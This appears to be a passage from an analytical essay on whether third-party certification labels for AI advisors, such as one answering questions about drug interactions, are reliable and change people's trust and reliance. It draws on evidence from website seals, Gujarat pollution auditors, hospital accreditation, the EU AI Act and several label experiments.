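A rival privacy seal from BBBOnLine, run by the Better Business Bureau, did better. BBBOnLine gave the seal only to businesses that belonged to a local bureau and had a satisfactory record of handling complaints, and it checked them against about three dozen rules. Only three of the 287 sites with this seal were untrustworthy. If the seal were worthless, about seven would be expected, and the chance of three or fewer would be roughly 7%. This is thin evidence for the seal, and when Edelman looked only at sites with forms or downloads, the seal's estimated effect was negative, though not statistically significant.

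BBBOnLine's care also made it slow. It had issued only 631 privacy certificates and had a backlog of applicants, and it later closed the programme to new ones. The bureau's reliability seal had some 50,000 members but involved less scrutiny of each, and Edelman found them somewhat less trustworthy than the privacy seal's members. Certifiers who check AI advisors thoroughly may likewise certify so few that most good ones lack the label.

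### Who pays the certifier and who checks its work

TRUSTe charged its members up to $7,999 a year and earned no fee from sites it refused to certify, so it had little reason to look hard at a member that was about to renew. The US Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, alleged that between 2006 and 2013 TRUSTe skipped more than 1,000 of the annual recertifications it had promised (FTC, 2015). TRUSTe settled for $200,000 without admitting wrongdoing (Los Angeles Times, *Regulators say Web privacy firm Truste deceived consumers*, 2014). Anyone who relied on the seal in 2010 would not have learned until 2014 that the site might not have been rechecked.

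None of this proves that payment was the cause, since a certifier can be lax for other reasons. To test this, someone has to change how certifiers are paid and see whether their verdicts change. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) did this with auditors of factories in the Indian state of Gujarat in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

Gujarat's most polluting plants had to choose and pay an auditor, who visited three times a year, measured what came out of the chimneys and drains, and reported to the state regulator. Auditors needed technical qualifications, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their licence for false reports. These safeguards were strong on paper, but many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements, since plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit and a proper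 audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000.

Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to a new arrangement for two years. They picked each plant's auditor at random and paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges repeated the measurements at 20% of the sites in unannounced visits called "backchecks". In the second year, accurate auditors earned more than inaccurate ones. Duflo and colleagues also backchecked some plants that had stayed under the old system, without warning their auditors.

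Under the old system, auditors reported 7% of plants as over the legal limit for particulates, a form of air pollution. In the backchecks, 59% were over it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the backcheck readings. If the backchecks were right, more than half of the auditors' reports of compliance were false. Chance would not put so many readings just below the limit, though a few of those plants may have been cleaner on the day the auditor came.

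The new arrangement cut false reports of compliance across all pollutants by about 80%. The published figures can also be used to calculate the most that a passing report could have told a reader. Under the old system, auditors passed about 85% of readings, while the backchecks passed only 56%. Even if auditors never failed a reading that was within the limit, a pass was at most 1.5 times as likely for such a reading as for one above the limit. Under the new arrangement, this maximum ratio rose to about 7. The certifier's test in the illustrative calculation above had a ratio of 3.

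Some auditors worked under both arrangements at the same time and reported more honestly at the plants where the fund paid them, so the reform did not simply bring in more honest people. Average pollution at the plants under the reform also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants, which had the most to lose from an accurate report.

AI certifiers could copy these changes only to a limited extent. Duflo and colleagues introduced them as a package, so they could not say how much of the effect came from random assignment, the central fund, the backchecks or the bonus. They suspect that the parts depend on each other, since a plant could bribe a well-paid auditor whom nobody was checking. Gujarat's regulator also had the power to punish plants, and in the year before the experiment it had cut off electricity or water to about 10% of those in the study.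 The plants had to submit to an audit, whereas a company that dislikes its assigned certifier can decline a voluntary label and lose only the label.

Backchecks would be cheap for AI advisors, though. A second tester could use an ordinary customer's account to ask the live product the certifier's questions, or similar new ones, on the same day. This would catch a certifier that passed a product without testing it, or a company that changed the model after the test. The tester would have to look like a customer, because a company that recognised the tester might serve a better model to that account. Advisor A's secrecy wouldn't prevent this, since the tester needs only its answers.

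### What the inspectors measure

Honest inspectors can still examine things that matter little to the people who rely on their inspections, and hospitals are the best-studied example. *Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals* (Lam and colleagues, 2018) compared 4,400 American hospitals using data from 2014 to 2017. Independent bodies had accredited 3,337 of them, including 2,847 by the Joint Commission, and state agencies had reviewed the other 1,063 (Commins, *Patient Outcomes No Better For Joint Commission–Accredited Hospitals Than Peers*). The patients were about 4.2 million people aged 65 and over, admitted for one of 15 common medical conditions or six common kinds of surgery.

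Among the medical patients, 10.2% died within 30 days at accredited hospitals and 10.6% at state-reviewed ones, Healthcare Dive reported. Among surgical patients, 2.4% died at both. Crist reports in Physician's Weekly that readmissions after medical treatment were also slightly lower at accredited hospitals (22.4% against 23.2%), while patients rated their experience slightly higher at state-reviewed ones. Hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission, the most prestigious accreditor, did no better than those accredited by others.

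Four fewer deaths per 1,000 medical patients would be a real achievement if accreditation caused it, but accreditation was a weak guide for choosing a hospital. The state-reviewed hospitals had also been inspected, so Lam and colleagues measured only what private accreditation adds to public inspection, a narrower comparison than the headlines implied. The value of inspecting hospitals at all could be much larger.

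Pellegrini (2019) argued in a column for the American College of Surgeons that researchers should study the outcomes that accreditation is designed to improve. Of 170 published articles with statistical analysis, Pellegrini counted 135 (79%) that favoured accreditation or certification, 22 that were neutral, nine with mixed results and four that were negative. This count overstates how strong the evidence is, because it gives a weak study the same weight as a study of 4,400 hospitals, and journals may be more likely to publish favourable results. *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare*, a systematic review, included 24 studies of patient outcomes. Fifteen found a benefit, five did not, and none found overall harm, but the favourable comparisons of death rates came from only two schemes, one American and one Danish.

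Part of the disagreement is over whether to ask if accreditation improves hospitals or if it identifies the better ones. Preparing for an inspection may make a hospital better, in which case accreditation is worth having even if accredited hospitals end up no better than others that started out ahead. But a patient choosing a hospital tonight needs to know which one is better now. On improvement, *Association between Accreditation and In-Hospital Mortality in Patients with Major Cardiovascular Diseases* found that deaths within 30 days from heart attack and stroke fell after accreditation in South Korean hospitals. Treatment for both may have been improving anyway, and a before-and-after comparison cannot rule that out. *Hospital accreditation in Mexico fails to improve the quality of healthcare* found no significant gains and a possible rise in deaths in hospital. Accredited hospitals might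 have begun to receive sicker patients, but deaths from heart attack rose too, which makes that explanation less convincing.

In the South Korean results, hospitals that met the accreditor's criteria for patient care, such as diagnosis, treatment and surgery, had lower death rates than hospitals that did not. Overall accreditation status is a weaker predictor. A second South Korean study, *Comparison of Major Clinical Outcomes between Accredited and Nonaccredited Hospitals*, found that heart attack patients were somewhat less likely to die in accredited hospitals but were not discharged sooner or readmitted less often. *Hospital Accreditation Type and Patient Safety Outcomes*, which compared the hospitals of two American accreditors, concluded that accreditation status alone does not reliably predict safety.

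The patient with two tablets would therefore learn more from a result for drug interactions alone than from a broad label. If Advisor A's certifier issued one mark covering interactions, privacy, staff training and record-keeping, good results on the other three could hide a poor one on interactions.

### What AI certifiers examine in late 2026

Several existing schemes could put a mark on an AI advisor, but most would not lead anyone to check whether a general chatbot gives correct advice about tablets.

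The most ambitious is the European Union's AI Act. It requires a conformity assessment, a check against the law's requirements, before a company may put a "high-risk" system on the market. The system must then carry the CE mark, the sign that a product meets EU rules. The requirements address bias, poor accuracy and robustness, unpredictable behaviour, vulnerability to attack and lack of transparency. But they do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. Those products include medical devices, according to the law firm White & Case in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

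The postponement happened largely because the technical standards were late. A company that follows an official European standard is legally presumed to comply with the matching part of the law. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, records that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard in October 2026 and are still developing the rest. That standard covers quality management in organisations that provide AI systems, so no official standard yet sets out how to test a high-risk system's accuracy.

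Until these rules apply, a CE mark on a health app means its maker claims to comply with other EU law, usually on medical devices. Software whose stated purpose is to guide diagnosis or treatment normally needs an assessment by an outside organisation, called a notified body. This is the closest thing in Europe to the certificate the patient wants. But it covers the purpose the manufacturer states, so if a company sells a general assistant and says it is not for medical use, the medical device rules will generally not apply, even if many people ask it about their tablets.

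The AI Act will leave the same gap. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists examples of high-risk uses, including scoring exams, sorting job applications, deciding on loans and AI in robot-assisted surgery. General-purpose chatbots are not among them. Companies that make large general-purpose models have their own duties under the Act, but the Commission has not yet requested standards for these models and offers a code of practice in the meantime. Even if a company follows the code, nobody has certified the medical advice its model gives.

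Even a high-risk system will not always face an outside examiner. The 2026 amendment confirms that if product law lets a manufacturer follow official standards instead of going to a notified body, the manufacturer keeps that option when the product contains AI. Among the listed sensitive uses, the amendment provides for outside assessors only for biometric systems, such as face recognition. Makers of the other listed systems will assess themselves, much as TRUSTe let its applicants do. Companies may also keep selling a type and model of system that was on the market before the deadline, without further certification, as long as they do not significantly change its design. This exemption may not last long for a product whose maker replaces the model every few months.

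In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. Most devices that need the FDA's permission get it through "clearance", which requires the maker to show that the device is about as safe and effective as one already legally on sale for the same purpose. The FDA collects its fee when the company applies, whatever it decides, so it has less to lose from a refusal than TRUSTe had. But a clearance covers only a specified use. A company could hold one for software that detects irregular heartbeats from a watch and sell a chatbot under the same brand that the FDA has never examined. A patient might well assume the clearance covers both.

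Any organisation that makes or uses AI can seek certification under ISO/IEC 42001, the management standard mentioned earlier. An auditor checks that the organisation has AI policies, assesses risks, gives named people responsibility and reviews its performance. Neither this certification nor the Joint Commission's voluntary one covers individual products. The organisation also hires its own auditor. Duflo and colleagues list the related environmental standard, ISO 14001, among the schemes in which the audited firm chooses and pays the auditor. In Gujarat, that arrangement worked badly until someone started to check the auditors.

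| Scheme | What an assessor examines | Who assesses | Whether it covers a general chatbot's advice about tablets |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | Accuracy, robustness, bias, security, transparency | The company itself or a notified body | Not unless the chatbot has a high-risk purpose; rules start in December 2027 and August 2028 |
| EU medical device law | Safety and performance for the stated medical purpose | Usually a notified body, for software that guides treatment | Only if the maker states a medical purpose |
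| FDA clearance | Equivalence to a device already on sale | The FDA | Only if the maker intends a medical use |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | How an organisation manages AI | An auditor whom the organisation hires | No, though the chatbot's maker can hold it |
| Joint Commission certification in AI use | How a health care organisation governs AI | The Joint Commission | No |

A company could therefore truthfully advertise Advisor A as certified even if nobody outside the company had ever asked it about a pair of drugs. If the patient can see the name of the certification scheme, she needs no technical knowledge to find out what it covers. A medical device clearance or CE mark for "advice on drug interactions" would count strongly in Advisor A's favour.

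Someone also has to check the private firms that do the assessing. Britain has tried to build an industry of such firms. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), published under a government that has since left office, counted over 524 companies offering AI assurance. These services measure and report whether AI systems can be trusted. The roadmap valued the market at £1.01 billion in 2024 and estimated that it could exceed £18.8 billion by 2035. Independent third parties make up a relatively small part of that market and, according to the roadmap, face numerous barriers. It treats the quality of their work as something government still has to find ways to support.

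TRUSTe grew in this way between 1998 and 2006, while the average quality of its members fell. If the market does grow more than eighteenfold in about a decade, many assessors will be new, and the companies hiring them will find it hard to tell good assessors from lenient ones, or may prefer the lenient ones. Backchecks like Gujarat's would be more useful at this stage than another label.

### Testing a model without its users

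A certifier's result could mislead the patient if its tests didn't include people like her, even if the certifier was independent, tested the current version of the advisor and asked only about drug combinations.

In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford gave 1,298 people in Britain medical scenarios written by doctors. They asked them what might be wrong and what to do, from caring for themselves at home to calling an ambulance. Some participants, chosen at random, could consult one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The rest used whatever they would normally use, such as a search engine.

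When the researchers gave the models the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right action in 56.3%. People who consulted the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. These people did no better than those without a model.

Some of the loss occurred because users left out symptoms that mattered, and some because they did not pick out the right condition when a model mentioned it among others. The usual, easier tests did not reveal these problems. The models did well on multiple-choice medical questions, and when Bean and colleagues had other language models play the patients, the results did not predict how real people would fare.

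The models in the experiment are old by the standards of late 2026. Newer ones know more medicine and are better at asking for missing details, which should narrow the gap but may not have closed it. ChatGPT's everyday health answers did not become safer with newer models, and MAI-DxO's questioning was tested only on simulated cases. The patient's question is also easier than most of the Oxford scenarios, because she can copy the names of both drugs from the boxes, whereas someone with a headache has to decide which of a dozen sensations to mention. But she may leave out her kidney disease, the dose, or the herbal remedy that she does not think of as a medicine.

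These omissions could reverse the ranking of two advisors. Suppose Advisor A is right about 97% of drug pairs and Advisor B about 93% when each has all the facts, but one user in five leaves out a fact that changes the answer. Advisor A never asks for the missing fact and gets all of those cases wrong, so it is right for about 78% of users. Advisor B asks about other medicines and illnesses and recovers the fact half the time, so it is right for about 84%. A certifier that tested both with complete descriptions would correctly report that A scored higher, and a patient who relied on that report would choose the advisor that is right for fewer users.

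Advisor B's published scores have the same weakness if its developer obtained them in the same way. Openness makes it easier for others to run a study with real users on a version that won't change mid-study, but they still have to recruit the users. A computer can finish a 3,000-question exam in an afternoon, while a study with 1,298 people takes months and has to start again if the company releases a new model.

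Regulators already require this kind of evidence for home blood glucose meters, whose makers must show that lay people get accurate readings when they use the meter themselves, as well as that it works in a laboratory. A certifier could hold an AI advisor to the same rule by recruiting people who take several medicines, letting them ask questions in their own words, and recording what they then decide to take. The label could list the result for those people alongside the score for the model alone, so that buyers could see from the difference how much the advisor depends on being asked the right question.

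## Whether certification labels change trust and reliance

Even a certificate based on tests with real users would not help the patient if she overlooked or misread the label. In several recent experiments on AI labels, some labels raised people's trust and others made no difference. In one experiment, a label raised trust only until people had used the system.

The findings depend heavily on what the researchers measured. They can ask a person how much she trusts Advisor A, ask whether she would use it, or give her its advice and record what she does. Asking is cheaper, and most studies of AI labels do only that. But someone who ticks "I would use this system" risks nothing, unlike the patient deciding whether to take a tablet on an advisor's advice.

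A label can also fail at several points before it affects a decision. Tausch and colleagues borrow a scheme from research on how people judge one another's personalities, in which a cue has to be relevant to the quality being judged and available to people, who then have to notice it and use it. Researchers can put a label on the screen, but they can't make participants notice it or give it weight. Participants may also give weight to a label that has little to do with quality.

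### Labels that raised stated trust

Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023), in *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, interviewed 12 people and then surveyed a census-representative sample of 302. They used the Digital Trust Label, an existing label that a Swiss non-profit foundation had developed for digital services in general. Participants read about three low-stakes uses of AI (recommending music, planning a route and comparing prices) and three high-stakes ones (diagnosing an illness, approving a loan and choosing whom to hire). The label raised both trust and willingness to use the AI in low-stakes and high-stakes uses, with a larger effect in the high-stakes ones.

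The same people judged the AI with and without the label. This design can detect small effects because differences between people don't affect the comparison, but it also shows participants what has changed. Someone who rates an AI doctor without a label and then with one can guess what answer the researchers expect. Scharowski and colleagues cite earlier work proposing that people behave in such scenarios as they do in real life, which is a large assumption to make about a patient who is afraid of a bad drug reaction.

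The interviews are a reason to doubt how useful the label's effect is to the patient, whose main worry is how well the AI system performs. Interviewees thought a label could ease their worries about privacy and data protection, but worries about performance were harder to settle. They strongly preferred independent audits and found criteria such as "fairness" hard to pin down.

In the first of three experiments in *Beyond Black Boxes* (de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026), different people saw the labelled and unlabelled versions, which makes it harder for participants to guess the study's purpose. The researchers recruited people through social media and direct messages, and excluded 38 who had agreed with "I have never used a smartphone", a statement included to catch careless answers. The remaining 128 were 28 years old on average. Most lived in Germany, and about nine in ten had a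 bachelor's or master's degree.

The questionnaire distinguished cognitive trust, a belief that the system is competent and reliable, from affective trust, which is closer to an emotional bond. The label raised both, along with people's intention to use the system. A statistical analysis indicated that it raised intention mainly by raising cognitive trust, which fits the label's purpose of vouching for competence. However, participants reported their trust and their intentions in the same study, so people who liked the idea of using the system may instead have described it as trustworthy for that reason.

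The sample was just large enough to detect a medium-sized effect. Small studies that find an effect tend to overstate it, because a smaller effect would not have reached statistical significance. The two later experiments also found that the label raised trust, so the result is unlikely to be a fluke, but the size of the effect remains uncertain.

In the second experiment, de Almeida and colleagues compared a plain label with one that listed principles of trustworthy AI. The longer label raised trust and intention further. This is a little worrying, because readers can't tell from a list of principles how often a system is wrong. A company could add such a list to Advisor A's label without improving the advisor's answers about tablets.

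Pfeuffer (2026), in *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, tested a traffic-light label that graded products from low to high trustworthiness. The design was based on Nutri-Score, a European nutrition label, and the scale on the European Commission's criteria for trustworthy AI. The 100 participants judged fictional smart fridges and voice assistants from fictional brands. The higher the grade, the more they trusted and accepted the product, the more they intended to use it, and the more they thought it was worth. The grade did not change their opinion of the brand.

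A graded label has one advantage over a simple seal, because a missing label can't be mistaken for a low grade. But a company would be unlikely to display the lowest grade unless the law required it. If grading were voluntary, most displayed grades would be good, and buyers would have to interpret a missing grade just as they now have to interpret a missing seal.

### How people judge the advisor without a label

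Pfeuffer's participants rated products without a label about the same as products with a middling grade. Pfeuffer had found the same in an earlier experiment with 102 people, where the label covered only data security and privacy. Pfeuffer calls this a bias because people gave moderate trust to products they knew nothing about.

An average rating was a sensible guess, because the participants did not know how many products carried the label or what kind of company applied for it. As the earlier calculation showed, whether the same guess would be right in a real market depends on how common the label is. While certificates for health AI remain rare, the patient would be right to treat Advisor B much like any other advisor she knew nothing about. If certificates became nearly universal, treating uncertified advisors this way would expose her to most of the advisors that had failed certification.

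In their third experiment, de Almeida and colleagues found that people who had seen a labelled AI system had less cognitive trust in an unlabelled one and were less inclined to use it. This is compatible with the result of Pfeuffer's earlier experiment, because participants there rated the unlabelled products before seeing any label. A patient who came across Advisor B on its own would therefore probably trust it moderately, and she would trust it less if she had just seen Advisor A's label.

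This drop in trust in B is an over-reaction unless B has failed the same test or nearly all advisors have such labels. It also gives companies a reason to buy a label even if it is weak evidence, since part of the benefit comes from making rivals look worse. A developer that would rather spend the money on inviting outside testers may feel forced to buy the label too.

### Labels that made no difference

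*In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) reports an online experiment in which seals generally did not change participants' stated trust in an AI system. Trust did rise among participants who trusted the institution that issued the seal. The researchers registered their plan in advance, so they could not choose a favourable analysis after seeing the data.

One explanation is that people extend their trust in a certifier to the products it certifies. Scharowski and colleagues describe certifiers as "trust surrogates", organisations that people trust in place of a product they cannot judge. On this account, a seal from an organisation that a person doesn't know or respect would not increase trust. But Wischnewski and colleagues' result for trusted issuers has a weakness. People decide for themselves which institutions they trust, so those who trust certifiers may differ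 from other people in many ways, including how they react to any official-looking mark. A firmer test would show everyone the same seal and randomly vary the issuer's name.

The same study found that participants understood the seals for formal verification (mathematical proof) least, yet wanted AI systems to have such verification more than anything else. People's demand for a label is therefore poor evidence that they know what it covers.

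In *Explained or Certified?*, Szymczyk, Szczuka and colleagues (2025) compared a certification seal with an explanation. According to a summary by the AI consultancy OwnYourAI, 436 people told an AI breakfast guide their preferences and dietary restrictions, then saw a seal, an explanation of how the system worked, both, or neither. Average trust was 3.86 with the seal and 3.89 with neither. The seal also did not make people feel they understood the system better.

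People who saw the explanation understood the system better, scoring 0.62 points higher out of 11 on factual questions about it than people who saw nothing. Those who saw both the explanation and the seal scored highest, at 8.75. But none of the three versions significantly raised trust. It was reasonable that better understanding did not bring more trust, since learning how a breakfast guide works may reveal its limits as well as its merits.

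If the four groups were about equal in size, the breakfast experiment could have missed a rise in trust of up to roughly 0.16 points but would very probably have detected one twice that size. Its failure to find an effect is therefore fair evidence that a new seal on a low-stakes product does little to change stated trust.

### What people did with the advice

The robo-advisor experiment by Tausch and colleagues comes closer to measuring behaviour. They asked 520 people in Germany to imagine they had inherited €100,000 and could let an online bank's advisor invest any part of it. The rest would sit in an account and lose value to inflation and fees. The advisor's portfolio mixed government bonds, property funds, shares and cryptocurrencies.

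Each participant saw one of four randomly assigned advisors. Three were versions of an AI called FinBot. One came with no information about checks, one with a certificate from TÜV, and one with a formal proof that it worked correctly. TÜV is a German inspection organisation that most Germans know from car safety tests. The fourth advisor was a human called Holger Müller, certified by the local chamber of commerce.

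| Advisor | Stated trust (1 to 5) | Average sum invested | Median sum invested |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, no information | 3.16 | €51,673 | €50,000 |
| AI, certified | 3.06 | €54,454 | €50,000 |
| AI, formally verified | 3.04 | €56,020 | €65,000 |
| Human, certified | 3.27 | €59,696 | €62,500 |

There were no statistically significant differences in how much people trusted the three AI advisors or how much money they gave them. Tausch and colleagues nevertheless point out that people gave more money to the verified advisor. They suggest that labels may influence what people do without changing what they consciously think, so questionnaires would miss the effect.

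These data are weak evidence. Participants invested anything from nothing to the full amount, with a standard deviation of about €31,000. With roughly 130 people in each group, the result for the certificate is compatible with anything from a fall of about €5,000 to a rise of about €10,000. The median rose sharply for the verified advisor, but participants favoured round sums such as €50,000 and €80,000, so a few people could have moved it a long way.

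Stated trust was slightly lower for the certified advisor than for the one without any information, and the data make a gain of more than about 0.1 points on the five-point scale unlikely. The experiment is therefore good evidence that this certificate did not raise stated trust, but weak evidence about whether it affected investment.

People who trusted their advisor more invested more, and differences in trust accounted for about a quarter of the variation in the amounts invested. This doesn't establish that raising trust would raise reliance, because some people may simply be more willing both to trust and to invest. If so, a label might raise a cautious person's trust rating without changing how much she invests.

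Whether the advisor was a human or an AI seems to have mattered more than the label. On average, participants gave Holger Müller about €5,600 more than they gave FinBot across its three versions, a statistically significant difference. The inheritance was imaginary, though, so participants risked no real money. Tausch and colleagues acknowledge this and plan a new version with incentives. Until then, the amounts are better evidence of what people intend to do than of real reliance.

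In another experiment, 644 people used an AI system to identify bacterial infestations, according to OwnYourAI's summary of the study *Certified But Imperfect*. The researchers varied whether the system had a certificate and how reliable it was, and recorded how people used its advice. Before using it, people trusted the certified system more than the uncertified one, with average ratings of 3.53 and 3.19. They also reported being slightly less vigilant about the certified system (3.67 compared with 3.87).

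After people had used the system, the certificate no longer directly affected their trust or vigilance, and the system's reliability mattered most. This is reassuring in the case of bacterial infestations, where people could apparently tell whether the system was doing well. But the patient will rarely find out whether an answer about her tablets was right, so the first impression the label gives her may last much longer.

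The certificate still affected what people did. When the system was unreliable, people followed its correct advice more often if it was certified. OwnYourAI presents this as more appropriate reliance, but appropriate reliance also requires rejecting wrong advice, and a person who followed every answer would score perfectly on this measure.

Suppose a label leads people to follow 15 more of every 100 answers an advisor gives, whether right or wrong. If the advisor is right 95% of the time, people follow about 14 more correct answers and at most one more wrong one. If it is right 60% of the time, they follow nine more correct answers and six more wrong ones. A researcher who counted only the correct answers would report an improvement in both cases. For drug interactions, where one wrong answer can put someone in hospital, the harm from six more wrong answers could easily outweigh the benefit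 of nine more correct ones.

In a 2026 trial with 2,610 people, warning labels on AI that flatters its users also changed how people perceived the AI but barely reduced its influence on them. If approval labels work the same way, a survey in which people report more trust in Advisor A would be weak evidence that they act on its answers.

### Why the results conflict

| Experiment | People | What carried the label | What the researchers measured | Effect of the label |
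|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scharowski and colleagues | 302 | Six everyday and high-stakes uses of AI | Trust, willingness to use | Rise, larger at high stakes |
| de Almeida and colleagues | 128 in the first of three studies | AI systems at high and low stakes | Trust, intention to use | Rise at both levels |
| Pfeuffer | 100 | Smart fridges, voice assistants | Trust, intention, value | Rise with each grade |
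| Wischnewski and colleagues | Not comparable | AI systems | Trust | None overall; rise among those who trusted the issuer |
| Szymczyk and colleagues | 436 | A breakfast guide | Trust, understanding | None |
| Tausch and colleagues | 520 | An investment advisor | Trust, imaginary sum invested | None that was significant |
| OwnYourAI's summary | 644 | A system that identifies bacteria | Trust before and after use, use of advice | Rise that faded with use |

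Differences in stakes explain part of the pattern. People have little need for certification before accepting a muesli recommendation, and Scharowski and colleagues found that labels had a larger effect for diagnosis and hiring than for music. But FinBot's label did not increase trust, even though participants were deciding what to do with €100,000. The money was hypothetical, so they may not have felt a need for reassurance. Those who did take the stakes seriously may have read the small print, which was discouraging.

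The issuer probably matters too. The breakfast guide's seal was new and had no reputation. But TÜV is one of the best-known certifiers in Germany, and its certificate did not raise trust in FinBot, so familiarity can't be enough. People may trust TÜV to find worn brake pads and still doubt that it can judge an investment algorithm. In the patient's case, a label on Advisor A from a hospital or medicines regulator should carry more weight than one from an equally famous organization in another field.

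Another explanation is that labels most affect people who are undecided. Tausch and colleagues cite research finding that website seals raise trust only up to a threshold. A rational person's trust would level off somewhat anyway. A certificate with the likelihood ratio of 3.6 used earlier would raise somebody's confidence in an advisor from 50% to 78%, but only from 95% to 98.6%. This could explain why labels fail to raise trust in products that people already like. It is less convincing for FinBot, since average trust was 3.16 out of 5 and had plenty of room to rise.

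The wording around the label seems to me the most neglected difference between the studies and the one that best fits the results. Participants who saw the certified FinBot also read that the certificate did not ensure that FinBot worked correctly, and their trust did not rise. In the experiments by de Almeida and colleagues, the extra text listed good principles, and trust rose. This explanation is a conjecture, because no experiment here compared the two kinds of text on the same product.

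The choice of measure can also reverse a result. In Pfeuffer's earlier experiment, participants trusted products more when the label was in words, but they were willing to pay more when it was a traffic-light graphic.

A label from a credible issuer probably gives people a modestly better first impression of an AI system they know little about, especially if they think the stakes are high. There is far less evidence that a label changes which advice people act on. The only experiment in the table that recorded people's use of advice found an effect on reliance, but its task was quite unlike the patient's.

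### Reading more into a label than it covers

A label can raise trust for the wrong reason if people believe it covers something it does not. Tausch and colleagues cite a 1999 study by Houston and Taylor of WebTrust, a seal for shopping websites that covered a shop's business and security practices. Shoppers who saw the seal also expected better products, and Houston and Taylor called this mismatch an "expectation gap".

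People can easily make the same mistake with the Digital Trust Label. It has 35 criteria on security, data protection, reliability and fair user interaction. An applicant has to fix any faults that outside auditors find, and a separate committee checks the auditors' report. The label lasts three years, with two further audits in that time. This procedure is more careful than many. But Scharowski and colleagues give examples of the criteria such as encrypting data, keeping the service running and treating users equally, and none of these concerns whether a diagnosis is correct. "Reliability" here means that the service stays available, but a patient could easily take it to mean that she can rely on the answers.

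The label nevertheless raised trust in high-stakes uses such as medical diagnosis. Part of that rise may be reasonable, because a company that looks after its users' data may be careful in other ways. The rest comes from reading more into the label than it certifies. The experiment can't separate the two parts, because participants rated how much they trusted the AI, not what they thought the auditors had checked.

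Overestimating what a certificate shows can be expensive. Suppose the patient has a question about a tablet, and following a bad advisor would cost her $500 on average. Asking Advisor A costs $5, and waiting for the pharmacy costs her $20 in inconvenience. If she correctly thinks that a certified advisor is good with probability 0.78, she expects asking A to cost 5 + 0.22 × 500 = $115, so she waits. If she treats the label as near-proof and puts the probability at 0.99, she expects asking A to cost 5 + 0.01 × 500 = $10, so she asks. Her mistake costs her $95 on average compared with waiting, although the certificate was honest and counted in A's favour.

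People read too much into approval even from a respected public regulator. In *Communicating Uncertainties About Prescription Drugs to the Public*, Schwartz and Woloshin (2011) surveyed 2,944 American adults about FDA-approved drugs. They found that 39% wrongly believed the FDA approves only "extremely effective" drugs, and 25% wrongly believed it approves only drugs without serious side effects. The FDA has been approving drugs for generations, and most Americans have taken some of them. Fewer people will understand what a new AI certificate covers.

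Labels may also make people feel that they know more than they do. In the robo-advisor experiment, participants rated how well they understood what their advisor did and where its limits lay. The average was 2.95 out of 5 for the AI without information, 3.16 for the certified one and 3.30 for the verified one, and the difference between the verified AI and the one without information was statistically significant. Tausch and colleagues see this as a welcome sign that participants had a clearer picture of the system. But some of the extra confidence was probably unearned, because the text about verification did not explain how FinBot chose investments, and the researchers concede that formal proof is an unfamiliar idea which they did not explain at length.

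OwnYourAI reports that a certificate made an unreliable system's failures violate people's expectations more, which lowered their trust. In the robo-advisor experiment, however, a loss did not clearly reduce trust in the certified or verified advisor more than in the unlabeled one. A certifier that lets the public read too much into its label risks its own reputation, but only if people can see the failures.

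A short explanation can correct some of this. Schwartz and Woloshin also asked participants to choose between a cholesterol drug known only to lower cholesterol and one shown to reduce heart attacks. Without an explanation, 59% chose the drug that reduced heart attacks, compared with 71% of those who had read that a better cholesterol reading does not always mean better health. When the choice was between two heartburn drugs, 34% chose the older one without an explanation, and 53% did so after reading that it takes time to establish a new drug's safety. Telling people which drug to ask for worked no better than the explanation alone. The choices were hypothetical, but the explanations changed them as well as people's beliefs.

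The certificate that failed to raise trust in FinBot may have worked properly. Participants read that TÜV had tested FinBot and that it met the necessary standards, but that this did not ensure that it worked correctly, and they trusted it about as much as people who had read nothing. A certificate with that limit should have roughly that effect on a patient who wants to know whether an advisor gives correct answers about tablets. Researchers who judge a label by how much it raises trust would count that result as a failure. A better experiment would give some participants a good advisor and others a bad one, with labels that accurately describe what a certifier had tested, and then count how often each group followed correct and incorrect advice.

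## Whether openness helps people who cannot inspect

Erlei and colleagues came close to testing good and bad advisors with honest labels, but they used published test scores instead of certificates. They gave 330 people 30 questions each, such as whether a photographed mole looked cancerous, whether a bank should grant a loan or whether a hotel review was fake. Participants could answer a question themselves or hand it to one of ten AI systems. A good system was right 90% of the time and a bad one 15%, which is much worse than guessing. Participants earned £0.10 for each correct answer.

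Some participants saw only the systems' names. Others also saw how accurate each system had been in testing. These scores were correct but incomplete. Every good system scored high, but so did a third of the bad ones, whose training data was too poor for them to do well outside the test. A high score was three times as likely from a good system as from a bad one, the same ratio as for the certifier's test in the illustrative calculation. Only bad systems scored low.

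Erlei and colleagues also varied how many of the ten systems were bad, without telling the participants. In the worst market, which had nine bad systems, another 30 people saw a rating of each system's training data as well as its score, so they could identify the good system with certainty.

| Bad systems in ten | Chance that a high scorer is good | Share of delegated questions that went to a bad system: names only | With scores | With scores and data ratings |
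|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 88% | 32% | 6% | not tested |
| 6 | 67% | 57% | 35% | not tested |
| 9 | 25% | 92% | 85% | 8% |

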